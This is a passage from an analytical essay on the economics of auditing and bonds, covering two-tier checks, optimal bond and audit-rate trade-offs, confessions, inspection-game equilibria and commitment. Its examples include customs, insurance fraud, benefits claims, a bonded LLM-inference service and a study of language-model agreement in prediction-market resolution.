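| Escalate 50% of flagged and 2% of unflagged reports | 383 | 41 | 18 |
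| Escalate 88% of flagged and no unflagged reports | 905 | 41 | 0 |

The cheap check cannot distinguish an agent with a flag rate of 5 per cent from an honest one, so the money spent on it is wasted, and both two-tier rules do worse against him than plain random auditing. An agent with a flag rate of zero looks cleaner than honest agents. Under the last rule he is also safer than they are, because they sometimes lose the bond by mistake. The best rule therefore depends on how well the most capable agent can hide, which the checker may not know.

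Dionne and colleagues allow for some hiding. In an extension of their model, fraudsters may be able to suppress warning signs, and the insurer cannot tell who has this ability. If every fraudster has the same chance s of suppressing a sign, the sign remains useful as long as

(1 − s)f > h.

In the running example, this holds until s reaches about 92 per cent. The best rule still has a cutoff, but the insurer must recalculate the likelihood ratios for a weighted average of fraudsters, giving more weight to those on whom extra investigations save the most money. The rule catches less fraud than before for the same number of honest claims investigated.

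The cutoff rule keeps total costs low when some fraudsters can hide. It does not protect the insurer from a fraudster who can suppress every sign, because an insurer following the rule never investigates that person's claims. An insurer with half a million claims averaging €1,284 can afford to pay a few fraudulent ones. But the rule is a poor guide when a single successful manipulation would do great damage. In those cases, e0 has to stay above zero.

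Ebrahimi and Franceschetti identify a similar limit in their model of a lender who scores applicants. If the score has no ceiling, the lender can raise the pass mark until only qualified applicants, who start closer to it, find it worthwhile to fake the remaining distance. If the score has a ceiling that unqualified applicants also find it worthwhile to reach, everyone reaches it and the score no longer separates the two groups. When at most half the applicants are qualified, such a score is useless to a lender who doesn't audit, but a lender who does can still accept all the qualified applicants and no others. A yes-or-no check has the same kind of ceiling, since a report cannot look better than unflagged.

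The checker also learns what the cheap check misses by verifying some unflagged reports. In the European insurer's data, 55 of the roughly 1,000 files that had aroused no suspicion turned out to contain some indication of fraud. A company that opened only flagged files would not have known about them and would have overestimated f.

### Clues and a limited budget

Dionne and colleagues' insurer can examine as many files as it finds worthwhile. Liu and Shen, in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (2026), consider an auditor with fixed budgets, such as a hospital trying to stop staff from looking at patient records without permission. The auditor announces a strategy, and an attacker who knows it chooses one of n targets. The auditor then spends one budget on preliminary investigations, such as interviews or document reviews, and the other on full audits.

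An investigation of the attacked target produces a clue with a probability that corresponds to f. An investigation of any other target produces a false clue with a lower probability, which corresponds to h. A full audit makes no errors, and if it covers the attacked target, the attacker receives a penalty instead of a reward.

In principle, the auditor needs a separate plan for every possible pattern of clues, and 50 targets can produce 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a thousand trillion. Liu and Shen therefore restrict the auditor to strategies in which the decision to audit a target depends only on whether that target produced a clue. They prove that, within this class, the auditor loses nothing by auditing every target with a clue, and they give an efficient method for finding the best one. The reasoning resembles that behind the red flags theorem, since an audit after a clue is less likely to be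 wasted. A more complicated strategy that compares clues across targets might still do better.

Two decisions remain random in Liu and Shen's solution, namely which targets to investigate and whether to audit a target without a clue. Suppose the auditor wants to audit an attacked target with total probability D and investigates it with probability x. Clues then account for x·f of the total, and the auditor must audit targets without a clue with probability

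(D − x·f) / (1 − x·f).

Suppose, in the running example, that the checker can afford the cheap check on only 20 per cent of reports. To keep D at 30.8 per cent, it must verify every flagged report and about 21 per cent of all the others. The average cost per honest report is then 11.3, compared with 15.4 without cheap checks. The cheap checks cost 0.2 per report and reduce the cost of verification by 4.3.

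Liu and Shen find the same pattern in simulations, averaging over 100 randomly generated games. In one set, with 50 targets, an audit budget of 5 and an investigation budget of only 0.1, cheap and accurate investigations improved the auditor's results considerably. In another set, with an audit budget of 1 and an investigation budget between 0.01 and 0.05, an auditor without investigations needed a larger total budget to do equally well. The difference was much larger than the amount spent on investigations at every level of accuracy tested.

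The auditor gains nothing by investigating the target that the attacker will choose, because investigations save money by showing where an audit is unnecessary, and at that target the attack is real. Investigations help by protecting all the other targets cheaply, which leaves more of the audit budget for the one under attack.

The simulations use random payoffs rather than data from real audits, and the attacker can choose a target but cannot affect the chance of leaving a clue. The results therefore show how much a small first stage helps when f is fixed, which is the most favourable case for such a stage.

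### Low results, large offences

In some settings the first tier is the agent's result, which the checker sees for free. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, studies an employer who observes a worker's output and can then pay to find out more about what the worker did. The employer could investigate at random, but in a variety of settings the best policy is deterministic and "lower-tailed", meaning that the employer investigates if and only if output falls below a critical level. Townsend's loan contract likewise verifies only poor results.

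The all-or-nothing cutoff depends on every investigation being the same size. When *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* lets the employer choose how much to spend on each investigation, with diminishing returns, the best amount falls gradually as output improves. A checker with several grades of verification could likewise use stronger grades on more suspicious reports.

Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, argues for "2-tailed" investigations, which examine results at both extremes. Likelihood ratios suggest whether to examine both extremes or only poor results. Poor output is the warning sign if the worry is laziness, but if agents can inflate their reports, an unusually good result may be at least as suspicious. A checker who examines only poor results will then miss the manipulation.

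The decision to escalate to the second tier can also depend on the size of the offence. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) distinguishes monitoring, which a regulator must carry out without knowing how serious an offence will be, from investigation, which can depend on the seriousness. It concludes that where some offences go unreported or investigation is too expensive, the regulator should deter small offences through monitoring alone, with fines that rise with the harm. For larger offences, the regulator should set the maximum fine and vary the rate of investigation.

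The inspector could take part of the bond for a small lie and all of it for a large one, and escalate cases more often when more is at stake. This would preserve marginal deterrence, because a larger lie would always bring a higher expected penalty.

A checker who can see how much each report is worth can apply the same idea to e0. In the running example, escalating 2 per cent of unflagged reports is enough to deter cheating for gains up to 18, even if the agent always evades the cheap check. For a gain of 100, deterring an agent who never triggers a flag requires escalating about 10 per cent, which raises the cost per honest report to 7.1. Random auditing without a cheap check would give the same protection at a cost of 5.1. The cheap check is therefore most useful when the agent is unlikely to have the skill or motive to evade it. For very valuable reports, a high rate of random verification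 may be better.

### Tiers in two recent systems

*EigenAI*, a service that pays operators to run language models for strangers, has two levels of checking. In a "light audit", a customer or other observer recruits a small random group of verifiers to rerun a job. These verifiers cannot take the operator's bond, though the system may pay them a small reward. In a "full challenge", the system draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by the size of their bonds, and each member reruns the job in secure hardware. If fewer than two thirds of the committee reproduce the operator's output exactly, the operator loses its bond, and part of the bond goes to the challenger and the verifiers.

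Unlike the customs scan, the first tier here is almost as accurate as the second. *EigenAI* fixes the hardware and software so that the same job always produces the same output, and in 10,000 test runs every result matched. A light audit by honest verifiers therefore catches almost any altered output and almost never flags an honest one, provided that they use the right hardware. When the test compared outputs from two generations of graphics card, none matched. The tiers differ mainly in price and in the power to impose a penalty. Here, f is roughly the share of jobs that receive a light audit.

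With flags this reliable, the red flags theorem implies that every mismatch should lead to a full challenge. The choice of jobs to audit should be random, as in Menichini and Simmons's model. *EigenAI* describes light audits as a deterrent in themselves because they keep the chance of inspection above zero, but in the formula they raise the catch probability only if someone challenges a mismatch. The paper gives no figure for the rate of light audits and leaves it to the system's governance process.

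The second system decides the outcomes of *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event occurs. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes an existing method, operated by the UMA protocol, that already combines a bond with two tiers. A participant posts a bond and states the outcome. If nobody objects within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days, the statement stands. About 1.5 per cent of statements are disputed, and UMA's token holders settle these disputes by a vote lasting two to four days. In the terms used here, e0 is zero, so a false statement is safe if no one disputes it.

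Kota tests whether disagreement among language models could instead serve as the flag for deciding which answers to accept automatically and which to send to people. Three models (one from OpenAI, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi whose outcomes were already known. Each received the same search results and gave a yes-or-no answer with a confidence level. The majority answer was right 82.9 per cent of the time.

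| Answers accepted automatically | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.9% |
| Unanimous | 82.3% | 88.3% |
| Unanimous, with above-median confidence | 47.4% | 97.9% |

When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8 per cent of the time. Confidence was informative when the models agreed but almost useless when they disagreed.

Kota's counts also give the equivalents of f and h, with wrong answers in place of manipulated reports. A split vote flags about 44 per cent of wrong answers and 12 per cent of right ones. The stricter rule, which flags every answer that isn't both unanimous and confident, catches about 94 per cent of wrong answers but also sends 44 per cent of right ones to people. It makes sense only if human review costs little compared with the harm from a wrong answer. Kota chose the confidence cutoff on the same questions used to measure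 accuracy, so the rule could do worse on new questions. The study also did not measure how accurate the human reviewers would be.

Disagreement is informative only if the models answer independently. In a second arrangement, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote, and overall accuracy fell to about 76 per cent. When Kota accepted only the half of the answers that looked most reliable, about 87 per cent were correct, compared with 97 per cent when the models answered independently.

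The models often made the same mistakes even without discussion. More than half of the wrong majority answers were unanimous, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. In one case none of the ten search results mentioned that the actor Glen Powell was to host *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models answered that he had not. Nobody had tried to manipulate these questions. An agent who wanted a false outcome accepted would look for questions on which all three models are wrong, so the 94 per cent is an upper estimate of f against deliberate manipulation.

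## How check cost sets the balance between audits and bonds

An importer who is deciding whether to lie compares the duty saved with the risk to the bond. What the customs office pays to open a container does not enter into this comparison, which is why neither threshold formula contains c. Cost matters because it limits how often the office can look. If the office can spend b per report on full verification and has no cheaper test, it can verify a share b/c of all reports. Leaving out wrongful forfeiture, the threshold becomes

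G* = B·d·b / (c − d·b)

if detection cancels the gain, and G* = B·d·b / c if the agent keeps it. Both hold as long as b is no more than c, since the office cannot verify more than every report.

With a budget of 5 per report, a bond of 1,000 and a detection probability of 0.9, halving the cost of verification from 50 to 25 lets the office check one report in five instead of one in ten. This raises the threshold from about 99 to about 220. Doubling the budget would have the same effect, while doubling the bond would raise the threshold from about 99 to only 198. The gap between halving the cost and doubling the bond is larger when checks are already frequent. At a cost of 12.5, the threshold is about 560. Doubling the bond then raises it to 1,125, while halving the cost again raises it to about 2,570. A good cheap check also raises the threshold, because it lets the office verify more manipulated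 reports on the same budget.

### The cheapest mix for a given gain

A designer who can choose both the audit rate and the bond has two bills to add up. Checks cost c times the audit rate, and the bond costs κB in lost interest. With the smallest audit rate that protects a gain of G, the total per report is

cG / (d(G + B)) + κB.

A larger bond shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where one more unit of bond saves as much on checks as it costs in capital, which gives

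B = √(cG / (dκ)) − G.

The matching audit rate is √(κG / (cd)). With c = 50, d = 0.9, G = 100 and κ = 0.01, the best bond is about 645 and the best audit rate is about 15 per cent. Checks then cost 7.5 per report and capital costs 6.5, for a total of 13.9. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Case | Bond | Audit rate | Total cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 645 | 14.9% | 13.9 |
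| Verification costs 25 | 427 | 21.1% | 9.5 |
| Verification costs 200 | 1,391 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| Capital cost is 0.0025 | 1,391 | 7.5% | 7.2 |
| Capital cost is 0.04 | 273 | 29.8% | 25.8 |
| Gain at stake is 400 | 1,091 | 29.8% | 25.8 |

The designer uses larger bonds when checks are expensive and more frequent checks when capital is expensive. Because of the square roots, these adjustments are proportionally smaller than the change in cost. If checks become four times as expensive, the designer halves the audit rate, and the total cost only about doubles.

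If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, the best audit rate is the same and the bond rises by exactly G, to 745. When a check costs very little, the formula gives an audit rate above 100 per cent and no longer applies. In the example, this happens when verification costs less than about 1.1. The checker should then verify everything and ask for a bond of 11, which is enough to offset the one lie in ten that verification misses.

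The capital cost depends heavily on how long the money stays locked up, so quicker verdicts reduce the need for audits. A κ of 0.01 corresponds to about five weeks at an annual interest rate of 10 per cent. If the checker releases the bond after one day and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the best bond is about 6,270, the checker verifies fewer than 2 per cent of reports, and the total cost falls to 1.7.

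The customs office usually pays for opening containers, while the importer pays for the capital tied up in the bond. An office that considers only its own budget will therefore ask for a larger bond than the mix of checks and bonds with the lowest total cost requires. What importers can afford, and how often honest ones lose the bond by mistake, may limit how much it asks for.

### Rare checks and large penalties

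As κ approaches zero, the best bond grows without limit and the best audit rate approaches zero. This is Becker's argument about fines, which tie up no money in advance. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) prove that the best fine for risk-neutral people is the largest possible one, because the authority could raise any smaller fine and examine people less often without changing anyone's behaviour.

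Larger penalties greatly reduce the cost of verification. If an agent keeps a gain of 100 and each check costs 50, deterrence with a penalty of 1,000 requires verifying about 11 per cent of reports, at an average cost of 5.6 per report. A penalty of 10,000 cuts that cost to 0.56, and a penalty of 100,000 cuts it to less than 0.06.

Becker cites the common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, along with estimates for seven felonies in American states that mostly agree. In his model, this pattern implies that real offenders like risk. A 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 have the same average loss, but the second is a bigger gamble, so someone who enjoys gambling fears it less. The best policy against such offenders combines a finite penalty with a probability of conviction well above zero. Becker also suggests that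 governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but caught few offenders because the cost of police and judges was more obvious than the cost of harsher sentences.

Polinsky and Shavell review other reasons to set a penalty below the maximum, including risk aversion. A huge fine that rarely falls on anyone exposes the people who might pay it to a lot of risk, so a smaller fine with more frequent checks can be better overall. But they also show that if only rule-breakers pay and the threat deters everyone, nobody bears the risk, and the maximum fine is best again. A bond lost only for manipulation is a penalty of this kind, so risk aversion matters for bonds mainly when the checker makes mistakes.

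A different reason is that one inspection often reveals many kinds of offence, which Polinsky and Shavell call "general enforcement". An officer who opens a container to look for leather shoes will also notice an undeclared box of belts. Suppose the office has to open 20 per cent of containers to deter a lie worth €20,000, and the largest bond that importers can post is €91,000. The same inspections deter a lie worth €1,000 if the importer forfeits about €4,600. Taking the full €91,000 for the small lie would not reduce the number of inspections, because the office still has to open 20 per cent of containers to deter the large one. The smaller penalty also preserves marginal deterrence.

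Harsh penalties can also lower the catch probability. Polinsky and Shavell mention work suggesting that juries convict less readily when the sentence is severe and that offenders try harder to avoid detection. Becker's argument holds the catch probability fixed as the fine rises, so it overstates the effect of a larger bond if importers respond by hiring better forgers.

Finally, complete deterrence may cost more than it is worth. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if the expected fine equals the harm, the authority can save money by checking slightly less often. The few extra offenders gain almost as much as others lose, so society loses very little. This assumes that an offender's gain counts as a benefit to society. Time saved by speeding might count, but few people would include the profits of fraud, and the case for tolerating some offences is weaker if such gains are excluded.

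In 2005, Polinsky and Shavell judged that many American fines were far below what offenders could pay. They suggested that authorities could double such fines and reduce enforcement without losing any deterrence.

### Why random audits beat certain ones

With a bond of 1,000 and a gain of 100 from lying, verifying about 10 per cent of reports is enough to make honesty the best choice. Verifying all of them would cost ten times as much and deter nobody else. The bond makes this saving possible. Without it, an importer caught lying would only have to pay the duty owed, so lying would risk nothing and only certain detection would remove the temptation.

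Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, study how a collector, such as a tax office, should combine payments and audits when it can never take more than an agent owns. The collector doesn't know the agent's wealth but can find out at a cost. The cap rules out Becker's unlimited penalties, but the most efficient schemes still generally use random audits. The audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest report because nobody gains by falsely claiming to be that rich. In the customs example, customs would never check importers who declare leather shoes and pay the full duty.

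Suppose poor agents own 100 and rich ones own 300, and the collector wants 50 from each poor agent and 150 from each rich one. Anyone caught lying loses everything. An honest rich agent keeps 150, while one who poses as poor keeps 250 unless the collector audits. If the collector audits 40 per cent of the agents who report being poor, a rich agent who lies keeps 60 per cent of 250 on average, which is 150, so lying gains him nothing over honesty.

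The collector can do better by charging 75 to everyone who reports being poor and returning all of it if an audit confirms the report. With an audit rate of one third, honest poor agents still pay 50 on average. A rich agent who claims to be poor now pays 75 and never gets it back, so lying is less attractive and the collector needs fewer audits. Border and Sobel prove that in an efficient scheme an honest agent is never worse off after an audit, and may receive a refund.

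A version of Becker's argument applies to refunds. Unless rewards are limited, the collector may want to promise an ever larger reward for honesty with an ever smaller probability. In one of Border and Sobel's examples, the collector's net revenue rises towards 9/8 as the reward grows but never reaches it. Border and Sobel rule out such schemes because agents would eventually stop believing the promise. Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) sets no such limit, but Kaplow and Shavell explain that the best reward in its model is finite because the agents are risk-averse.

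Border and Sobel cite earlier work by Reinganum and Wilde in which the collector must charge a lump-sum tax and the best audits are predictable rather than random. The random scheme relies heavily on commitment, because auditing an honest agent costs the collector both the price of the audit and the refund.

### Letting agents confess

A checker can also save money by letting agents admit manipulation before it decides whether to verify their reports. Suppose the bond is 1,000, the checker verifies 20 per cent of reports and detects 90 per cent of the manipulation it examines, and agents keep their gains. A manipulator loses 180 on average. If the checker charges only 179 for a confession, a risk-neutral manipulator will confess. Manipulation is barely more attractive than before, and the checker has one fewer report to consider verifying. Polinsky and Shavell give a similar example with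 a $1,000 fine, a 10 per cent chance of detection and a $99 charge for those who confess.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that any policy without confessions can be improved in this way, as long as processing a confession costs nothing. The saving comes only from people who offend despite the penalty. If 5 per cent of agents manipulate and each check costs 50, confessions reduce the average checking cost per report from 10 to 9.5. If the bond deters everyone, confessions save nothing. Confessions are more useful when violations can happen by accident, as when a careful firm has a chemical spill or an importer discovers that a supplier's invoice was false. An early confession may then also limit the damage.

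Several details affect the size of the saving:

- Collecting a payment from everyone who confesses takes more work than collecting from the few whom the checker would have caught. In the example above, confessions stop saving money if each payment costs more than about 12 to process.
- Errors in verification make confessions more valuable, because the checker needs a higher audit rate to maintain deterrence and so saves more on each confession. They also have a strange consequence. In the model every guilty person confesses, so everyone whom verification condemns is innocent.
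- Confessions save little if checking consists of watching a crowd. A police officer at the roadside has to stay there even if some drivers admit in advance that they will speed.
- If the authority knows that an offence has happened and only needs to find the culprit, a single confession ends the whole investigation.

A confession should cost more when the evidence of manipulation is stronger. In the earlier two-tier example, the checker verifies half of flagged reports and 2 per cent of the others. With a bond of 1,000, a manipulator should pay 450 to confess after a flag and 18 after a clean result. Since the cheap check flags 60 per cent of manipulated reports, the average payment is 277, the same as the expected loss without confessions. Manipulators therefore gain nothing by waiting for the result before they confess. If the price were flat, they would wait and confess only after a flag.

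Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to offences of different severity. An agent might admit a small offence to hide a large one, so the authority should still examine some of those who confess to minor offences. It should examine people who report no offence at the highest rate and never examine those who admit the worst one. Kaplow and Shavell think real authorities make too little use of confessions, because the discount for confessing is often small even when the chance of detection is low.

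### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

When many agents choose at once, the same audit policy can lead to several equilibria, and some may be much worse for the checker than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for the best policy assuming that agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the checker. The checker could be a benefits agency with so many applicants that no single one affects the overall numbers. Each applicant belongs to a category but can claim to belong to another, and higher categories pay more. The agency commits to an audit rate for each category. The model assumes that audits are always accurate, and extending the results to imperfect audits is still an open problem.

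One example has two equally common categories, which pay 1 and 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment forfeits 4 if audited, and each audit costs the agency 1. Applicants in the lower category get 1 by telling the truth and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, where p is the audit rate for high claims. They all lie if p is below one quarter and tell the truth if it is above. At exactly one quarter they are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they lie. Das and colleagues calculate that the agency's payoff is 0.25 in that equilibrium and almost 1.875 when p is just above one quarter.

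This example has no best audit rate. Any rate above 0.25 works, but 0.25 itself fails, so the agency can always find a rate that costs less by moving closer to 0.25, such as 0.251 instead of 0.26. The safe stake threshold G* has a similar problem, because an agent whose gain is exactly G* has no reason to prefer honesty. A cautious checker should keep the gain at stake slightly below G*.

With more categories, dishonest applicants all choose the false claim with the highest expected payoff. Applicants whose true category pays more than this claim tell the truth, and those whose category pays less lie. The agency therefore has to decide which categories' applicants should find honesty worthwhile and which false claim to leave slightly more attractive than the others. With m categories, there are roughly m² combinations of these choices, and the paper's algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy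 in time proportional to m². If the agency doesn't know how many applicants belong to each category, it can learn from repeated rounds. Its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, even if the mix of applicants keeps changing.

In simulations by Das and colleagues, raising the cost of an audit from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced the agency's payoff but didn't change the best audit rates. When they raised the penalty, the best audit rates fell and the payoff rose. This fits the single-agent formulas, in which the audit rate needed for honesty depends on the penalty but not on the audit cost c. Cost can still determine whether honesty is worth enforcing. In another simulation, when most applicants belonged to the top category, the best policy was to let everyone claim it.

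Das and colleagues prove that when an agency pays for each audit, it gains no advantage from looking at all the claims before choosing its audit rates, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

A fixed number of audits can also stop deterring lies if many applicants lie at once. In the two-category example, half the applicants honestly claim the higher payment, so auditing just over a quarter of them takes about one audit for every eight applicants. If everyone claims the higher payment, the same number of audits covers only one claim in eight, and each applicant gains by lying because the others do. To prevent this, the agency needs more than one audit for every four applicants, twice as many as it would use if everyone were honest. An agency that sets its budget from a year of honest claims could therefore have too few audits if enough people start lying.

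## Whether anyone has a reason to check

The agency in Das and colleagues' model announces its audit rates and then carries out the audits, even in a year when every claim is honest. A checker that has not committed to audit rates decides case by case whether a check is worth its cost, and checking honest agents is never worth the cost.

### The equilibrium without commitment

Suppose a checker that catches a manipulated report receives R, its share of the forfeited bond, and avoids L, the loss the manipulation would have caused it. A check costs c and detects manipulation with probability d. For now, we assume that there is no cheap check and that honest reports always pass.

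If the agent manipulates with probability m, a check brings in m·d(R + L) on average. The checker will verify every report if this is more than c and none if it is less. In both cases the agent would then want to change his behaviour, so in equilibrium the two amounts are equal:

m = c / (d(R + L)).

The agent must likewise be indifferent between lying and honesty, so the checker verifies at the smallest rate that would deter him under commitment, which is

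a = G / (d(G + B))

if detection cancels the gain and G/(dB) if he keeps it. In both cases m is the same.

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. The agent's gain from lying and the bond determine how often the checker checks, while the cost of checking and the checker's rewards determine how often the agent lies. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same equilibrium for an inspector who collects the whole fine and loses as much from an undetected violation as the violator gains.

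In this example, a check costs 50 and detects 90 per cent of manipulation. Manipulation brings a gain of 200, and the checker receives half of a forfeited bond of 1,000. Each manipulation that the checker misses costs it another 500. The first row of the table gives the equilibrium under these assumptions, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Case | Reports manipulated | Reports verified | Manipulated and not caught |
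|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.6% | 18.5% | 4.6% |
| Gain of 20 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Check costs 25 | 2.8% | 18.5% | 2.3% |
| Checker bears no loss (L = 0) | 11.1% | 18.5% | 9.3% |
| Bond of 2,000, checker still receives 500 | 5.6% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| Bond of 2,000, checker receives 1,000 | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.4% |

With a fixed budget, lowering the cost of each check increased the number of audits. Here, it reduces manipulation without changing the audit rate, because a checker who pays less for each check will keep checking when there is less to find.

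The equilibrium exists only if the gain from catching a lie is large enough to justify checking. If c exceeds d(R + L), which is 900 in the example, nobody checks and the agent always manipulates. The equilibrium also requires a bond large enough to deter an agent who is certain to face verification, which is only about 22 in the example.

### What "safe" can still mean

The formula for m does not include the agent's gain. An agent who could gain 20 manipulates as often as one who could gain 200, because the checker responds to the smaller temptation by checking less. The safe stake threshold is therefore zero. A checker who could commit to the same audit rate of 18.5 per cent would deter manipulation for every gain up to 200. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti so treat the deterrence they calculate for announced audits as an upper limit on what a lender who cannot commit can achieve.

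A designer can still get a weaker guarantee, limiting how often manipulation happens, by making it worthwhile for the checker to look for rare cases. Keeping manipulation to 1 per cent in the example requires R + L to be about 5,560, so if the checker's own loss is 500, the bond must be large enough to pay the checker about 5,060.

The average loss also has a limit. The agent's average takings from undetected manipulation are

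cBG / (d(R + L)(G + B))

per report, or 9.3 in the example. This figure rises with G but never exceeds cB/(d(R + L)), which is 55.6. Like the insurer's cutoff rule, such a limit is useful only where no single lie can do ruinous damage.

If agents differ in how much they could gain from manipulating and the checker cannot tell them apart, a threshold reappears. The checker is willing to randomise only when 5.6 per cent of agents manipulate, and these will be the agents with the most to gain. Everyone else strictly prefers to be honest. The threshold is therefore the gain that about 94 per cent of agents fall below, and it depends on how much agents in the population could gain.

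### The paradox of penalties

Doubling the bond in the example, with the checker's reward fixed at 500, cuts verification from 18.5 to about 10 per cent but leaves manipulation at 5.6 per cent, so more manipulation goes undetected. Tsebelis (1990) argued more generally, in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*, that under a wide range of conditions a more severe penalty does not change how often people offend in equilibrium.

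This contradicts Becker's advice to combine heavy penalties with little enforcement. Spengler, of the University of York, explains that Becker's result applies when the offender faces fixed odds of detection. Ishikawa and Fontanari write in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) that Tsebelis called it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to reason this way about an opponent who reacts. Police choose where to patrol partly by how many people speed, so a driver who treats the chance of meeting a patrol like the chance of rain makes this mistake.

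One objection to Tsebelis's result is that a larger penalty often benefits the checker too. If the checker's reward doubles along with the bond, manipulation falls to about 3.7 per cent. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, the inspector keeps the fine, so a heavier fine reduces both violations and inspections. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, and applies this criticism in particular to tax evasion, where the fine is revenue for the state. Tsebelis's logic still holds, since the larger penalty reduces violations only by changing what the checker earns. But designers who raise the bond should also raise the checker's share in money terms.

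Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter*, split the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components and used empirical studies to estimate them. In the revised game, the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, but not necessarily in the desired direction. For example, if agents fight the loss of a 2,000 bond in court and each case costs the checker 100, catching a lie is worth 900 to the checker instead of 1,000, and manipulation rises to 6.2 per cent.

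The paradox also depends on every check costing the same. Suppose instead that each additional check costs more than the last, because the office starts with idle staff and then has to pay overtime. Let the next check cost 50 when the office verifies 18.5 per cent of reports, and proportionally less at lower rates. Doubling the bond still reduces verification to 10.1 per cent, but the next check then costs only about 27, so the office is willing to keep checking at that rate even if only 3 per cent of reports are manipulated. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, assume such rising costs in a model of an accountant whose work an investor may re-examine. In their model, a heavier penalty makes the accountant work harder even though the investor checks less. This seems the most serious objection to the paradox in its exact form, since few real inspectorates can keep adding checks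 at a constant cost per check.

Ishikawa and Fontanari object to the assumption that people calculate. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better. If both populations are infinite, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles around Tsebelis's equilibrium. In finite populations, chance eventually pushes everyone into the same behaviour. Crime usually dies out there if the penalty is either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, so intermediate penalties are the riskiest. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the initial crime rate rather than the penalty, and a low initial rate surprisingly leads to a population made up entirely of criminals.

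These citizens never try anything they have not seen a peer do, so once crime has disappeared it cannot come back, even if every inspector has stopped working. A newcomer willing to experiment would then find crime profitable. The simulations therefore show how heavy penalties could end a wave of crime, but they are weaker evidence that crime would stay away. Real people may differ from both models. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts.

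### Announcing the same rule in advance

The inspector can avoid the paradox through inspector leadership, which means committing to an inspection rule and announcing it in advance. Maschler imagined using a "roulette wheel" to decide in each period whether to inspect. In a general two-player version, von Stengel proves that the best rule to announce uses the same inspection probability as the equilibrium without commitment, so only the other player's response changes.

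At a checking rate of 18.5 per cent, the agent is indifferent between honesty and cheating, but the checker could make honesty strictly better by raising the rate to 18.6 per cent. Von Stengel argues that the agent must therefore be honest in equilibrium, since the checker can get as close as it likes to full compliance at the original rate.

In the example, a checker without commitment loses an average of 27.8 per report, counting checks, rewards and undetected manipulation. A checker that announces the same audit rate and keeps to it loses only the cost of the checks, which is 9.3. The agent's average payoff is zero in both cases. Commitment also makes larger bonds useful again. If the bond is doubled, the checker can announce a rate of only 10.1 per cent and still keep agents honest, which reduces its costs to 5.1.

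### What makes the announcement credible

A checker that has made this announcement finds nothing in its checks and could save 50 by skipping the next one. Skipping is hard to detect because the rule is random. An office that opens 18.5 per cent of containers will leave ten in a row unopened about 13 per cent of the time. Fifty unopened containers in a row would be strong evidence of a broken promise, but by then many false declarations could have gone through.

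Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, cites the same difficulty as a reason courts can hardly enforce a promise of random inspection. He adds that inspectors may lack the money to keep such a promise. The United States Environmental Protection Agency enforces emission standards fixed by law, but Congress sets its budget each year, so it cannot promise to audit a given percentage of firms.

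Ahmadzadeh examines whether a commitment to something else could replace a commitment to inspect. A regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm, and only the firm knows the lowest limit it can meet without closing. If the firm closes, both sides get nothing. The firm can accept a standard limit or send a message that should lead to an inspection, after which the regulator sets a limit to suit the firm. The regulator would like to skip the inspection to save its cost, so she commits in advance to an impossibly strict limit for any firm that sends the message and is not inspected. Skipping the inspection would then close the firm, which would be worse for her than paying for the inspection.

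With this self-punishing fallback, a regulator who can commit only to pollution limits does as well as the best scheme of predictable inspections. She still does worse than a regulator with full commitment, who would inspect at random and set a more generous limit for firms found to be truthful. A regulator who can commit only to inspections does no better than one who can commit only to limits, and sometimes does worse. A simple rule requiring the regulator to inspect any firm that asks can also be enough, as long as inspection costs less than the benefit of keeping even the dirtiest firm open.

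The model has no fines or bonds, so it applies to the customs office only by analogy, but it does suggest a practical rule. A public lottery could pick the containers to inspect, and the law could forbid the office to release a chosen container or collect its duty until an officer has filed an inspection record. Everyone could then verify that the selection was random, and the office would lose more by skipping a chosen container than by opening it.

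Another option is to hire a separate inspector and pay for results. Agarwal and colleagues note that such a supervisor can restore commitment but may collude with the agent. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, find a further problem if the authority sees only how many offenders the inspector catches. In their example, the share of people who offend is 1 − pT, where p is the probability of detection and T is the fine. With a fine of 1, the inspector catches 21 offenders per hundred people whether the detection probability is 30 per cent, which yields 70 offenders, or 70 per cent, which yields 30. The authority must pay the same in both cases, so the inspector chooses the one that takes less work.

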